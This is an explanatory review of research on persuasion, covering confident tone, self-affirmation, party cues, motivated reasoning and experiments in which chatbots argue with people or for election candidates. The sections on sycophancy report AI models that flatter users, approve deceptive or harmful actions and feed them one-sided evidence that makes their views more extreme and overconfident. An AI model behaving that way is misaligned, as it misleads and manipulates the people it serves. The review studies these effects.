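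Sounding sure is also risky for a speaker who turns out to be wrong. Jones and colleagues review studies of advice in which people relied more on advisers whose confidence matched their accuracy, such as those who were right nine times in ten when they said they were 90% sure. An adviser who is always certain loses influence once listeners can check the answers.

Chatbots also lose influence when people notice that they are wrong. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for the right or wrong answer to each question. The partner was either an AI or a human who earned money for persuading them. After quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had argued against, the share of its recommendations they followed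 fell from 73% to 60%. With human partners, the share barely changed.

The human comparison makes it unlikely that these quiz takers were just more stubborn than others. Perhaps people expect an AI to know the answers, so they take an error as a sign that something is wrong with it. Jones and colleagues similarly found that trust in AI advisers started high but fell after evidence of mistakes. Neither study varied how confident the AI sounded, so they show that an AI is penalized for being wrong, but not whether it is penalized more for being confidently wrong.

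### Do words of conviction explain AI's lead over humans?

In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's recommendations 67.5% of the time and human persuaders' 59.9% of the time. To find out why, Liu and colleagues counted three kinds of words. Maximizers, such as "completely" and "totally", express the highest possible degree. Boosters, such as "deeply", express a high degree, and hedges, such as "maybe", express doubt.

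Claude used more maximizers than the humans, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. The researchers estimated that this could explain about 1.5 percentage points of Claude's 7.6-point lead in compliance, or a fifth of it. They based this on Claude's rate of maximizers being 0.15 units higher and each extra unit going with 10.4 points more compliance. Claude also used fewer hedges and fewer boosters, but neither predicted whether people followed its advice.

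The words may not have caused even the 1.5 points. Nobody randomly assigned persuaders to use words like "completely", so those who did may also have had better arguments. DeepSeek v3, a model that Liu and colleagues tested in a second study, used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders provide stronger evidence against the explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did. Adjusting for all three did not reduce the AI's lead.

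The two studies may disagree because they gave persuaders different tasks. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI systems sent long messages full of facts about policies. In the quiz, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and often argued about trivia, where there may be little evidence to offer besides one's own certainty. Persuaders can also sound sure without using any of the counted words. For example, "The charge cut traffic by 18%" contains no maximizer but expresses no doubt. The word counts therefore don't rule out an effect of apparent confidence, but there is little reason to think it explains most of AI's advantage.

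### Chatbots that express uncertainty

Researchers can test the effect of tone more directly by changing only a few words in an answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this with AI explanations, replacing "definitely" with "likely" or "might" whether or not the explanation contained an error. It also cites earlier findings that a confident tone raises trust even in wrong answers, while a hedged tone lowers it.

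Lower trust is useful only if the chatbot hedges when it is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the ideal case in a task people did with an AI partner. The researchers knew which of the AI's answers were wrong and hedged only those. People then accepted 34% of the wrong answers, compared with 59% when the AI didn't hedge. Their acceptance of correct answers fell only from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two acceptance rates thus doubled from 20 points to 40.

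No real chatbot can hedge on exactly the answers it gets wrong, since a system that could identify those answers could correct them. When the AI hedged according to its own measured uncertainty, it sometimes hedged on correct answers, which made people less inclined to believe them.

The way an AI expresses its confidence also matters. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which percentages helped people judge when to trust an AI, though some people find percentages hard to interpret or act on. Phrases such as "very confident" may be easier to understand, but people disagree widely about what they mean.

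These experiments tested advice on questions with right answers. Someone using a chatbot to win votes would have less reason to make it hedge, and the evidence doesn't show how much hedging would weaken a political argument full of facts.

### Chatbots that agree too readily

Sycophantic chatbots, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, can also make people more confident. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

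*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 people in total. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effects. But participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that challenged them as highly biased.

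The fall in certainty after a challenge contrasts with Tormala and Petty's experiments, in which people who resisted a challenge became more certain. The findings are compatible, since certainty could fall on average but rise among people who felt they had won the argument. But the average fall suggests that arguing with a chatbot doesn't usually entrench people's views.

The third experiment separated a sycophantic chatbot's validation from the one-sided facts it gives. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* that some chatbots agreed or disagreed with people and gave supporting facts, while others did so without any facts. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation. This is a problem for a simple self-validation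 explanation, which would predict that praising people's thoughts is enough to strengthen their attitudes.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how one-sided evidence could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a user is guessing the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any three even numbers" are equally likely. If 10 sets of numbers fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10, then the set 8-10-12 has a 1 in 10 chance of coming up under the narrow rule but a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one. If the chatbot offers that set as an example, the odds in favour of the narrow rule should rise from 1:1 to 10:1, a probability of 91%. A second such example should raise them to 100:1, or 99%.

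That reasoning is correct if the chatbot picks its examples at random from those that fit the true rule. But if the user has guessed the narrow rule and the chatbot picks examples to match that guess, the examples are no evidence of which rule is true, yet the user still becomes almost certain of the guess.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. After each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and said how sure they were.

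| Chatbot's instructions | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sets that contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| Be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| Show sets that fit the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the task, with no instructions on choosing sets | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot, which had no special instructions, made people about as overconfident as the one that deliberately confirmed their guesses. Explicit flattery did not make people more overconfident than the ordinary chatbot did, which again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than praise.

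In this game, however, people had no evidence except what the chatbot showed them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 people making 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The standard AI was sycophantic, since it was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their initial leanings, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together.

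Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom wrongly predicted that the AI would push people further apart. Instructing the AI to be much more sycophantic weakened its moderating effect, but even then it did not make people's choices significantly more extreme than they were without AI. The most likely explanation is that the AI still mentioned considerations people had overlooked.

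This result conflicts less with the political experiments than it first appears to. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, only from some models instructed to agree or disagree. Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with AI instructed not to be sycophantic, so their experiments don't show how people would have felt without any AI. People may also have already heard most of the arguments about abortion or gun control, so a chatbot has less new information to offer that could moderate their views.

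Even so, people who chatted with the standard AI were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that they had made the best decision. Their accuracy on questions with right answers also improved by a similar amount, so at least some of the extra confidence was justified.

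## Does self-affirmation make people more open to unwelcome arguments?

Being sure of an attitude usually makes it harder to change, but feeling secure about oneself might make it easier. The leaflet about the traffic charge implies that Ben, by driving to work, is harming children like his own daughter. He thinks of himself as a good father, so he has a motive to look for faults in the leaflet. The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people want to see themselves as good and capable overall, not necessarily in every part of their lives. If so, remembering that he is a loyal friend could offset the threat to Ben's view of himself as a father. This is called self-affirmation, and it should make the leaflet less painful to accept even though it has nothing to do with traffic.

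Other theories didn't predict this. Cognitive dissonance theory holds that people feel uncomfortable when new information clashes with their beliefs, and thinking about friendship doesn't remove the clash. Earlier research had also found that people with high self-esteem resisted persuasion more. In *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) reply that those experiments mostly used weak messages on subjects people hardly cared about, such as whether penicillin was a wonder drug, so participants had little reason to feel defensive.

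### The writing exercise

In the usual procedure, people rank a list of traits and values, such as a sense of humour or relations with friends, then write for a few minutes about why their top choice matters to them, often describing a time when it did. The control group writes about why a low-ranked value might matter to someone else, or about something neutral. Cohen and colleagues had one control group list everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours, because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation. Researchers leave out values connected with the message. For instance, the list omitted religion when people were about to read a report on the death penalty.

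In theory, the writing reminds people of their worth, which makes the threat matter less. They then have less reason to find fault with the evidence, so they judge it more fairly and accept it if it is good. An experiment can find an effect on one of these steps without finding any change in attitude.

In the first of three experiments by Cohen and colleagues, 72 students with strong views on the death penalty did one of the writing tasks, then read an invented scientific report that contradicted those views. Affirmed students responded more favourably to the report on a combined measure, which included how reasonable and informed they thought its authors were. But their attitudes to the death penalty moved towards the report by only 1.74 points on a 13-point scale, compared with 1.56 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

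In the next experiment, with 80 students, the researchers replaced the writing with praise. They told the affirmed students that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of how well they read other people. Of these, 61.9% moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 39.5% of those who were told nothing about their score. The difference was barely statistically significant.

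The last experiment again used a writing task, which 64 students completed after reading a debate about abortion. On nine-point scales, unaffirmed students rated the debater on their own side 1.7 points higher than the opponent. The gap was only 1.0 point among affirmed students, mostly because they rated their own side's debater lower.

These experiments suggest that affirmation makes people judge evidence more even-handedly. They give little reason to think the writing exercise changes political attitudes, since the only experiment that tested this found no effect.

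### Health messages

The evidence on health is better. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015), a meta-analysis of 144 experimental tests, found small benefits for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Standardised effect (95% interval) | Tests | Average number of people per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the message | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | 34 | 101 |
| Intending to change | 0.14 (0.05 to 0.23) | 64 | 87 |
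| Changing behaviour | 0.32 (0.19 to 0.44) | 46 | 59 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 24, the effect on acceptance would be about 4 points.

The largest effect is on behaviour, which is odd. If affirmation worked by making people accept the message and then intend to change, its effect should shrink at each step. The correlation between intentions and health behaviours is about 0.5, so a gain of 0.14 in intentions should produce a gain of only about 0.07 in behaviour. Another 2015 meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages*, found that effect sizes for intentions did not predict effect sizes for behaviour.

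Affirmation may change behaviour in some other way, perhaps by helping people cope with the effort. But the behaviour tests were the smallest, and small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance. If researchers published the significant results more often, the average effect of 0.32 is too high.

### Political experiments that found little

In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*, Lyons, Farhart and colleagues pooled 11 experiments by separate teams, with about 8,300 people in total. The outcomes included factual beliefs, conspiracy beliefs and dislike of the other party. Self-affirmation theory predicts an effect only on people who feel threatened, so the researchers looked for one in the groups with most reason to feel threatened, such as strong partisans.

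On average, self-affirmation had almost no effect on the influence of factors such as partisanship. With every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1, the pooled estimate of the change was 0.00 (interval −0.011 to 0.006). An average reduction of much more than 1 point on a 100-point scale is therefore unlikely, although an average across such different outcomes is hard to interpret.

This is strong evidence against using affirmation as a general cure for partisanship, but weaker evidence about whether it makes people easier to persuade. Only six of the experiments, with about 1,900 people, gave participants information about the issue. The project's largest experiment, with 3,799 people, tested whether affirmation alone made people less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that suited their party. The project also began with a request for unpublished studies, whatever their results, and studies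 that find no effect are more likely to remain unpublished. Even so, the six experiments that provided information supported the theory no more than the others did.

### When openness makes people less persuaded

If affirmation makes people judge messages more fairly, it should sometimes make them reject one. Good, Harris and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* with 125 British sixth-form students, almost none of whom were physically active for at least an hour every day. After an affirmation or control task, the students read that they should be this active to avoid a higher risk of heart disease.

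Affirmation made the message more persuasive to inactive students but less persuasive to those who were already active for an hour on about half the days of the week or more, who had some reason to doubt that they needed to do more. Good and colleagues had predicted both results, so they weren't explaining the reversal after the fact. However, they measured acceptance only by how far students agreed that the information was persuasive, and the evidence for the reversal was modest (p = 0.03).

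Good and colleagues describe earlier experiments that fit the same idea. When a message cited unreliable evidence linking caffeine to breast disease, people who had self-affirmed felt less at risk than those who hadn't, and were less inclined to cut down on caffeine. In a study of safe limits for eating tuna, self-affirmation increased concern among people who exceeded the limit and reduced it among people who didn't. Good and colleagues also quote the psychologists Peter Harris and Tracy Epton as saying that self-affirmation "is not a technique for increasing persuasion".

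On this view, affirmation should increase the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones, as elaboration does in Petty and Cacioppo's model. Hanel, Roy and colleagues (2023) could test this in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate*. They had 303 people, mostly students, write about either their most important value or drinks, then rate four strong and four weak arguments for keeping English university tuition fees at £9,250 a year. Small groups then debated the arguments on camera.

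Linguists coded the debates for intellectual humility without knowing which task each person had done. People who had done the self-affirmation task scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, which meant that they engaged more with what others said, made fewer remarks such as "obviously", or agreed less automatically. But these people didn't find the arguments any more persuasive, and they were no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

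Hanel and colleagues suggest that the debate made everyone examine the arguments closely, leaving affirmation little to add. This is only partly convincing, because people rated the arguments before the debate, so only expecting to debate could have had that effect. A simpler explanation is that the strong arguments weren't much stronger than the weak ones, with average ratings of 3.8 and 3.5 out of 7. Either way, the experiment shows that people can become more open-minded in a debate without becoming easier to persuade.

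### Did anyone predict the exceptions?

Researchers have proposed many conditions for affirmation to work. *Reconceptualizing Self-Affirmation With the Trigger and Channel Framework* (2019) lists three: people must face a psychological threat, they must have the resources to change, and the affirmation must come at the right time relative to both. The need for a threat follows from Steele's original theory, but the full list came after years of variable results. A meta-analysis found that the conditions fit past studies, but it doesn't show that they predict new ones. It is also unclear what "resources to change" would mean for someone who only has to change their mind about the death penalty.

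The evidence for the prediction about argument quality is also mixed. Hanel and colleagues note that in the main supporting experiment, affirmation helped people distinguish strong from weak arguments only if they considered the issue very important.

Researchers have even made opposite predictions about who should respond most. Good and colleagues expected affirmation to help most with the people furthest from the recommended behaviour, and Ma and colleagues expected it to work better on people who engage in the criticised behaviour than on people who don't. Branković, Budžak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of experimentally induced self-affirmation on the openness to meat reduction*, predicted that people who ate meat most often would respond least. In their preregistered experiment, affirmation made people more willing to reconsider eating meat, though how often they ate it limited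 the effect. Both predictions are plausible, since people with the most to feel guilty about also have the most to give up. If a theory allows either result, its proponents need to specify which one they expect before they see the data.

How self-affirmation works is also uncertain. In Ma and colleagues' piracy experiment, some students wrote about their achievements after admitting to piracy. This raised their agreement with the anti-piracy message by about a point on a nine-point scale, apparently by improving their mood, and did not reduce the threat to their self-image. Cohen and colleagues found no significant effect of affirmation on mood. In the tuition fees experiment, affirmed people felt more empathy and gratitude, but were also sadder and less content. Better mood therefore can't be the whole explanation, but there is also little direct evidence that affirmation works by reducing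 threat.

### Flattery, agreement and listening

Suppose a chatbot is about to give Ben an argument for the traffic charge. It would affirm him, in Steele's sense, by having him reflect on something he already values that has nothing to do with traffic. Telling him that he is unusually thoughtful would be flattery, and telling him that he is right to call the charge unfair would be agreement.

The distinction between affirmation and agreement matters because agreement may strengthen the attitude that the chatbot is trying to change. Sycophantic chatbots, for example, made people more certain of their political views. Flattery is harder to separate from affirmation. The only significant effect on attitudes that Cohen and colleagues found came from praising students, and this was close to flattery because the praise was false and came from someone else.

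*Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (Itzchakov and DeMarree, 2022) describes a good listener as attentive, curious and non-judgemental, and able to understand a view without sharing it. Such listening gives speakers psychological safety, the feeling that they can speak honestly without being rejected. In the experiments the paper reviews, people who talked about an issue to a good listener became less defensive and saw more of both sides, and their attitudes became less extreme, even though nobody had tried to persuade them.

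Many campaigners believe that listening makes persuasion more effective. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) reduced prejudice through conversations in which canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters. Because the conversations combined listening and stories, they can't show which of the two reduced prejudice.

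*Listen for a change* tested the effects of listening and storytelling separately. Professional canvassers spoke with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser practised high-quality listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects lasted at least five weeks. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the issue, but the story worked just as well without it.

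This is much better evidence about persuasion than the small experiments on listening alone. It doesn't test self-affirmation, because being heard is different from reflecting on one's values, but both are supposed to lower defensiveness.

Doctors face a similar choice when a patient repeats a myth about vaccines. *The empathetic refutational interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* (2024) tested a method in which doctors draw out a patient's concerns and show understanding of the motives behind them before correcting the myth. The four experiments had 2,545 participants, most of them hesitant about or opposed to vaccines. According to Pulse, the method had small effects on vaccine acceptance compared with facts alone, and 69% of the hesitant people who experienced the empathetic style preferred it. Affirming a patient's concern isn't self-affirmation in Steele's sense, because it addresses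 the belief at issue.

### Could a chatbot affirm people before arguing?

No published experiment appears to have had a chatbot affirm users and then try to persuade them. In the closest study, *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with an AI about undocumented immigrants or, in the control group, about smartphones. The immigration conversations reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations, and a reduction of 2.6 points out of 100 remained five weeks later. Attitudes changed most when the AI asked people about their own experience of immigration, they said they had none, and it told them an immigrant's story. But the researchers didn't test conversations with and without affirmation, so the experiment can't show whether affirmation would help.

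Simulations can't settle the question either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) had language models play the participants in classic experiments where people change their attitudes to fit something they have done. Self-affirmation should reduce that change but initially increased it. The expected result appeared only after the researchers clarified the scenarios, for example by explaining what "desirability" meant.

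A proper test would randomly assign people to write about a trait they value or about breakfast, and then to chat with an AI that either argues for the traffic charge or discusses cats and dogs. The table shows invented figures for average support for the charge, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Writing task | Neutral chat | Persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 40 | 48 |
| Valued trait | 42 | 54 |

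The chatbot's arguments add 8 points without affirmation and 12 with it, so affirmation makes them 4 points more effective. A study with only persuasive chats would show a 6-point benefit, because it would include the 2 points that affirmation adds without any arguments.

Detecting a 4-point benefit would take a large sample, because the estimate combines the chance errors in four averages. With a standard deviation of 24 and *n* people in each group, the standard error is 24 × √(4/*n*). An 80% chance of detecting the benefit requires a standard error of no more than about 1.4 points, which means about 1,130 people per group, or 4,500 in total. Also measuring attitudes before the writing task could reduce the total to about 1,600, if the earlier and later answers were correlated at 0.8. Recruiting only people who drive into the city and oppose the charge would make the arguments more likely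 to threaten them.

Ideally, the chatbot would also use strong arguments with some people and weak ones with others, although this would require an even larger sample. If affirmation makes people judge arguments more fairly, it should make only the strong ones more persuasive and may make the weak ones less so. If it just puts people in an agreeable mood, it should make both more persuasive.

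## How far does group identity limit what arguments can do?

The traffic leaflet threatened Ben's view of himself as a good father. Other messages threaten people as members of a party, a nation or a religion. Group identity, or social identity, is the part of a person's self-image that comes from belonging to such groups. If Ben's party has spent a year campaigning against the traffic charge, supporting the charge could feel like joining the other side, however good the evidence about asthma is.

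### Why people listen to their own side

The simplest reason to trust a message from your own group is that its members probably share your values. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, argues that a group's position also affects what people think they are judging. In a 1948 study by Solomon Asch that Cohen describes, students who heard that their peers disliked "politicians" thought of corrupt officials, while students who heard that their peers liked politicians thought of statesmen such as Franklin D. Roosevelt. Similarly, if Ben hears that his party opposes the charge, he may picture a tax on people who can't afford to live near their work. If it supported the charge, he might picture cleaner air.

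People can trust a messenger from their own party more without being much more persuaded by the message. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans trusted a messenger from their own party 1.0 point more than one from the other party, and Democrats 1.3 points more. But a messenger from their own party raised support for the technology by about 0.4 points in each group.

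It is less clear whether people read their own group's messages more carefully. Cohen cites two papers by the psychologist Diane Mackie and her colleagues. The 1992 paper suggests that people who know their group's position see less need to examine the arguments, while the 1990 paper suggests that they may examine them more. The elaboration likelihood model allows for both.

### Following the party

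In Cohen's first experiment, 72 strongly liberal or conservative American students read an invented newspaper report about a welfare policy. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with medical insurance and other benefits. The stringent version paid $250 a month for a year and a half. Cohen also randomly assigned whether 95% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans in the House of Representatives backed the policy in the report, or the reverse.

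The table shows average support for the policy on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Policy and its supporters | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

In Cohen's study, support from their own party raised liberal students' ratings of a policy by 2.3 points and conservative students' ratings by 2.8. The content of the policy made much less difference, and conservatives even preferred the generous policy to the stringent one when Republicans backed it. Yet when Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinions, they gave most weight to the details of the policy and their own philosophy of government, and least to what a typical Democrat or Republican believes.

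The students understood the policies. When students in later experiments heard nothing about the parties, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives preferred the stringent one. They also paid attention. Conservatives who knew the parties' positions said they had read just as carefully as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details.

Cohen concludes that the party's position changed what the policy meant to students. The evidence is mixed. In a fourth experiment, the party's position affected which facts students assumed about the policy and which moral values they connected with it. But in the third experiment, the thoughts students listed were no more favourable to the policy their party backed, although Cohen had predicted they would be.

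The first experiment had about nine students in each group, all chosen for their strong views, so the size of the effect is unreliable, though its direction isn't in doubt. Tappin and Hewitt write in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* that perhaps hundreds of experiments have shown that party cues (signals of where a party or its leader stands) influence opinions. Liberals and conservatives respond to these cues about equally, according to a meta-analysis cited in *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*.

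How strongly people follow their party depends on what else they know. In research described by LSE (2019), Democrats would take either side of a debate about sales and income taxes if their party did, but stopped once they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of poor people's income than of rich people's. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested information and careful thinking separately in two large experiments. Giving people information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not.

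This fits Cohen's attentive students, who thought about the policy and followed their party anyway, but it fits less well with how much information they had about it. Perhaps $250 a month means little to a student who doesn't know what other welfare programmes pay. Cohen found no sign that students who knew more about welfare followed their party less, but that comparison involved only 54 people and could easily have missed a difference.

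### Are people who reason well more biased?

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports the conclusion one wants. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, thinks people often do this to stay in good standing with their group, and calls this identity-protective cognition. It makes some sense, because Ben could lose friends over his opinion of the traffic charge, while that opinion will almost certainly not decide whether the city adopts it.

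In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this with tables of numbers that are easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example with invented data. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the 298 cities with gun control and 84% of the 128 cities without it, but comparing only 223 with 107 can make gun control look worse.

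When the figures seem at first glance to count against gun control, an opponent can stop there, but a supporter has a reason to check them. Checking only helps people who can work out the percentages, so on Kahan's theory numerate people should be the most divided, and Kahan and colleagues found that they were.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating it. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave similar problems about immigration to 746 Western Europeans. They report reproducing the effect, but did not find that highly numerate people were more polarised. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* found motivated reasoning in general, but not more of it among the numerate. Kahan objected that this second study shouldn't be called a failed replication, because it had a different sample size and spread of numeracy and political views.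 One of its authors largely accepted the point, in emails that *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) reprints.

This objection is harder to make against *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large, nationally representative American sample and five contentious issues. More numerate people read the tables more accurately whether or not they liked the answer. However, people in general were more accurate when the answer suited their politics, even after the researchers adjusted for their existing beliefs about the issue.

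So people do seem to interpret evidence in their own side's favour, but being good with numbers probably doesn't make this bias worse. It is less certain that loyalty causes the bias. Someone who already believes that gun control works has a good reason, apart from loyalty, to double-check a table that suggests it doesn't. Adjusting for earlier beliefs should remove this explanation, and is possible because party and belief are far from identical. In two samples in *Reasoning about climate change*, partisanship and beliefs about climate change had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.44. But a short survey measures beliefs imperfectly, so the adjustment may not have removed all of their influence.

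### Do unwelcome facts backfire?

If people defend their group's beliefs against evidence, correcting those beliefs might even strengthen them. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported this "backfire effect" in 2010. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it did.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) looked for more examples of backfire in five experiments with over 10,100 people and 52 political issues, and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections made liberals' beliefs significantly more accurate on 85% of the issues, moderates' on 96% and conservatives' on 83%. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier version of the paper covered 36 issues and found one apparent backfire, again about Iraq's weapons. With so many issues and several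 political groups, chance alone can be expected to produce one or two odd results.

These experiments measured beliefs about facts, and Ben could accept a fact about asthma while still opposing the charge. Alexander Coppock has studied what people want and intend to do. His experiments on campaign advertisements also found similar effects on Democrats and Republicans. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 Americans. When facts about vaccines had any effect, they raised the intention to get vaccinated by similar amounts among strong Democrats, strong Republicans and everyone in between. Coppock calls this moving "in parallel".

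Endorsements, however, evidently can backfire, though here people reacted against the messenger rather than the facts. In October 2020, hearing that Donald Trump endorsed a vaccine made Republicans more willing to get it and Democrats less willing. By April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing.

Baxter-King and colleagues also use "parallel" for messages that had no effect on anyone, so the word slightly overstates their results. The two largest experiments, on mask guidance, were precise enough to rule out party differences of more than 5 percentage points, but the experiments on vaccine information were smaller and less precise.

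### Why disagreement doesn't prove bias

Two people can shift their views in the same direction in response to evidence and still disagree afterwards, which can make the shift hard to see from outside. Suppose Anna thinks it 80% likely that a traffic charge would reduce asthma attacks, and Ben thinks it 20% likely. They then read that attacks fell in another city after it introduced a charge, a result that is twice as likely if such charges work as if they don't. Anna's estimate should rise to about 89% and Ben's to about 33%.

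Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, says that each of them should multiply their odds by two:

- Anna's odds rise from 80:20, or 4:1, to 8:1. Her probability is now 8/9, or about 89%.
- Ben's odds rise from 20:80, or 1:4, to 2:4. His probability is now 2/6, or about 33%.

Anna and Ben moved in the same direction, Anna by 9 points and Ben by 13. But a pollster who spoke to them only afterwards would find Anna nearly certain and Ben still doubtful, and might conclude that Ben had ignored the evidence.

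Even if Ben had barely changed his mind, this wouldn't prove that he was biased. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that the city would have announced good news whatever happened. An honest city would report a fall with a probability of 0.8 if charges work and 0.4 if they don't, while a dishonest one would always report it. Ben should then expect the announcement with a probability of 0.9 if charges work and 0.7 if they don't. His odds that charges work rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which raises his probability from 20% to 24%.

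Ben might distrust the city only because he dislikes the charge. Polls can't settle this. *Exposure to Arguments and Evidence Changes Partisan Attitudes* (Tappin, 2021) points out that they don't show what the same voters would have thought if their leader had taken a different position or none. To find out, researchers have to keep the argument the same and randomly vary the pressure on people's loyalty.

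### Arguments against the party leader

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested whether arguments persuade partisans less when their party's leader disagrees. They recruited more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Trump or Biden in 2020 and asked each about five of 24 policy issues. Before answering, people saw their leader's position, a message arguing against that position, both, or neither. One message for Trump voters, quoted in MIT IDE's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*, argued that waterboarding suspected terrorists produces little useful intelligence.

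The messages worked about equally well on people who knew that their leader disagreed and on people who didn't know. If loyalty stopped people from taking in arguments, the messages should have worked less well on the first group. The leader's position did change people's minds, often by more than the message did, but people seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of evidence and add them up. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, independently reanalysed the data and confirmed the result.

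This is the best evidence that party loyalty doesn't close people's minds, because the researchers randomly assigned both the argument and the leader's position. But many Trump voters must already have known where he stood on border restrictions, so some of the people who saw no position were under the same pressure as those who did. That would hide part of any interference, but it can't easily hide all of it, since the leaders' positions changed opinions and so must have been news to many participants.

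The researchers mention as another limit that they showed people the leader's position without any reasons for it (MIT Sloan, *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought*, 2023). In ordinary politics, partisan media supply those reasons every day, and Ben's party would have an answer ready for the argument about asthma.

Cohen's results can be reconciled with these, because a party's position can have a large effect on opinion without stopping an argument from having its usual effect. If Ben's party lowers his support for the charge by 20 points and a good argument raises it by 5, he will look like a loyal partisan even though the argument worked.

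### Talking to the other candidate's chatbot

Few decisions involve party loyalty as directly as voting. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters in three countries to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the resulting gap in ratings between people who talked to one candidate's chatbot and people who talked to the other's.

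| Election | Participants | Gap in points (95% interval) | Gap when the chatbot avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 (Harris and Trump) | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 (Carney and Poilievre) | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 (Trzaskowski and Nawrocki) | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

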